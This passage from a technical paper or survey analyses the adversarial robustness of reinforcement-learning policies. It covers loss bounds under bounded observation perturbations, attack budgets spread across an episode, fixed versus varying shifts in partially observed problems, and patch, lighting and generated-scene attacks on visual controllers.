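The same $\epsilon$ severely harms one agent and barely affects another, while $\beta$ predicts the size of the loss fairly well. The measured loss stayed within $\beta$ in 77% of the 48 combinations of robot, agent and tolerance. Some losses were much larger than $\beta$. For example, SA-PPO lost 128 on Walker2d with $\beta = 40$.

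A theorem in the paper bounds how far the loss can exceed $\beta$, but the bound is far too loose to use. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty weight of 0.2 and advantages of at most 1 in absolute value, it allows an excess of about 2.5 million. The theorem also doesn't cover the later approximations. Network bounding still gives a valid superset of actions for the chosen limits, but nothing guarantees that the loss will be tolerable.

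Discounting also hides late failures, because distant rewards count for little. On Hopper with $\beta = 40$, a PA-AD attack cut WocaR-PPO's discounted return of 268 by 22 points, well within the tolerance, but halved its undiscounted return from 3,358 to 1,663.

### Perturbations linked across time

An attacker might have one perturbation budget for the whole episode. Using a ball with the full budget as its radius at every step still gives a valid superset of the actions the attacker can induce, but worst-attack backups then let the attacker reuse the full budget each time. Dividing the budget by the number of steps isn't safe, since the attacker can use it all in one step.

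A tighter calculation adds the remaining budget $b$ to the state. For a deterministic policy without memory, let $c(s,a)$ be the smallest perturbation that triggers action $a$. Then

$$V(s,b) = \min_{a:\, c(s,a) \le b} \Big( R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\, V\big(s',\, b - c(s,a)\big) \Big).$$

The controller that brakes below 10 metres needs a perturbation of 2 to brake at a true distance of 12 metres. If the distance stays at 12, a total budget of 5 allows two braking steps, while a ball of radius 5 allows braking at every step. Network bounding can give a lower bound on $c(s,a)$. Using this bound in place of the exact value keeps $V$ a valid lower bound, because it only gives the attacker more freedom.

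Other errors are constant, as when a badly calibrated sensor always reads 1 metre too high. The usual set covers these, but it also covers errors that change from step to step.

In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*, Kraske, Ho and colleagues (April 2026) study this difference in partially observed problems, where the true state determines only the probabilities of the possible observations. They ask how large $\delta$, the limit on the change in each probability, can be before a given policy, which may have finite memory, loses more than a tolerated amount. $\delta$ can't replace $\epsilon$ in the perturbation ball because it limits the change in probabilities, not the distance between an observation and the true state.

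One paper compares a fixed shift with one that can depend on everything that has happened so far. In its example, a rover must decide whether to cross sand that is passable only if it is small and angular or large and smooth. When the sand is large and angular, a rover that has already read the size correctly will cross and get stuck if it misreads the texture. If it has already misread the size, misreading the texture too makes it stay off the sand.

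Suppose both cases are equally likely, the rover misreads the texture 20% of the time, and the attacker can raise or lower that rate by 10 percentage points. If the attacker must make the same change in both cases, the effects cancel out and the chance of success stays at 50%. If the attacker can change each case separately, raising the error rate to 30% in the first and lowering it to 10% in the second reduces the chance of success to 40%.

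Allowing the error to vary is therefore conservative if the real error is fixed, but it is also much easier to compute. Kraske and colleagues prove that the fixed version is NP-hard, while the varying version takes polynomial time because the attacker needs to know only the controller's current memory, not the full history. In their tests on three standard problems, the extra caution made almost no difference, as random sampling found fixed shifts that did just as much damage. The shift needed to cause a 5% loss varied widely between problems. It was only 0.003 in Tiger, where an agent listens at two doors to find out which one hides a tiger, but 0.14 in RockSample, where a rover looks for valuable rocks.

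### Patches and altered scenes

A sticker on a road sign can change a few pixels completely and leave the rest unchanged. A ball of radius $1/255$ doesn't contain such a change, so the usual set can miss actions that the sticker would trigger. Bounding can still handle this with one run for each possible sticker position, in which the covered pixels can take any value and the others stay fixed. The full action set is then the union of the sets from these runs. A 5-by-5 patch has 6,400 possible positions on an 84-by-84 screen, so this needs 6,400 bounding runs per state.

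A change in lighting affects all pixels together. If it adds the same amount to each pixel and that amount is at most $\epsilon$, the ordinary ball contains the change, so the action set computed for that ball is valid but loose. A zonotope with one generator describes the change exactly and also works for larger shifts. Camera rotation is harder to handle because even a small turn can change a pixel from black to white. We would need to treat the angle as the input and bound the rotation along with the network. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest extending their training to rotations and brightness changes but test neither.

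*Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* notes that some recent attacks use image generators to produce realistic but misleading scenes. Without a precise description of the scenes an attacker can produce, there is no defined input region over which to bound the policy's actions. Testing many generated scenes gives only an under-approximation of the set of actions the attacker can induce.
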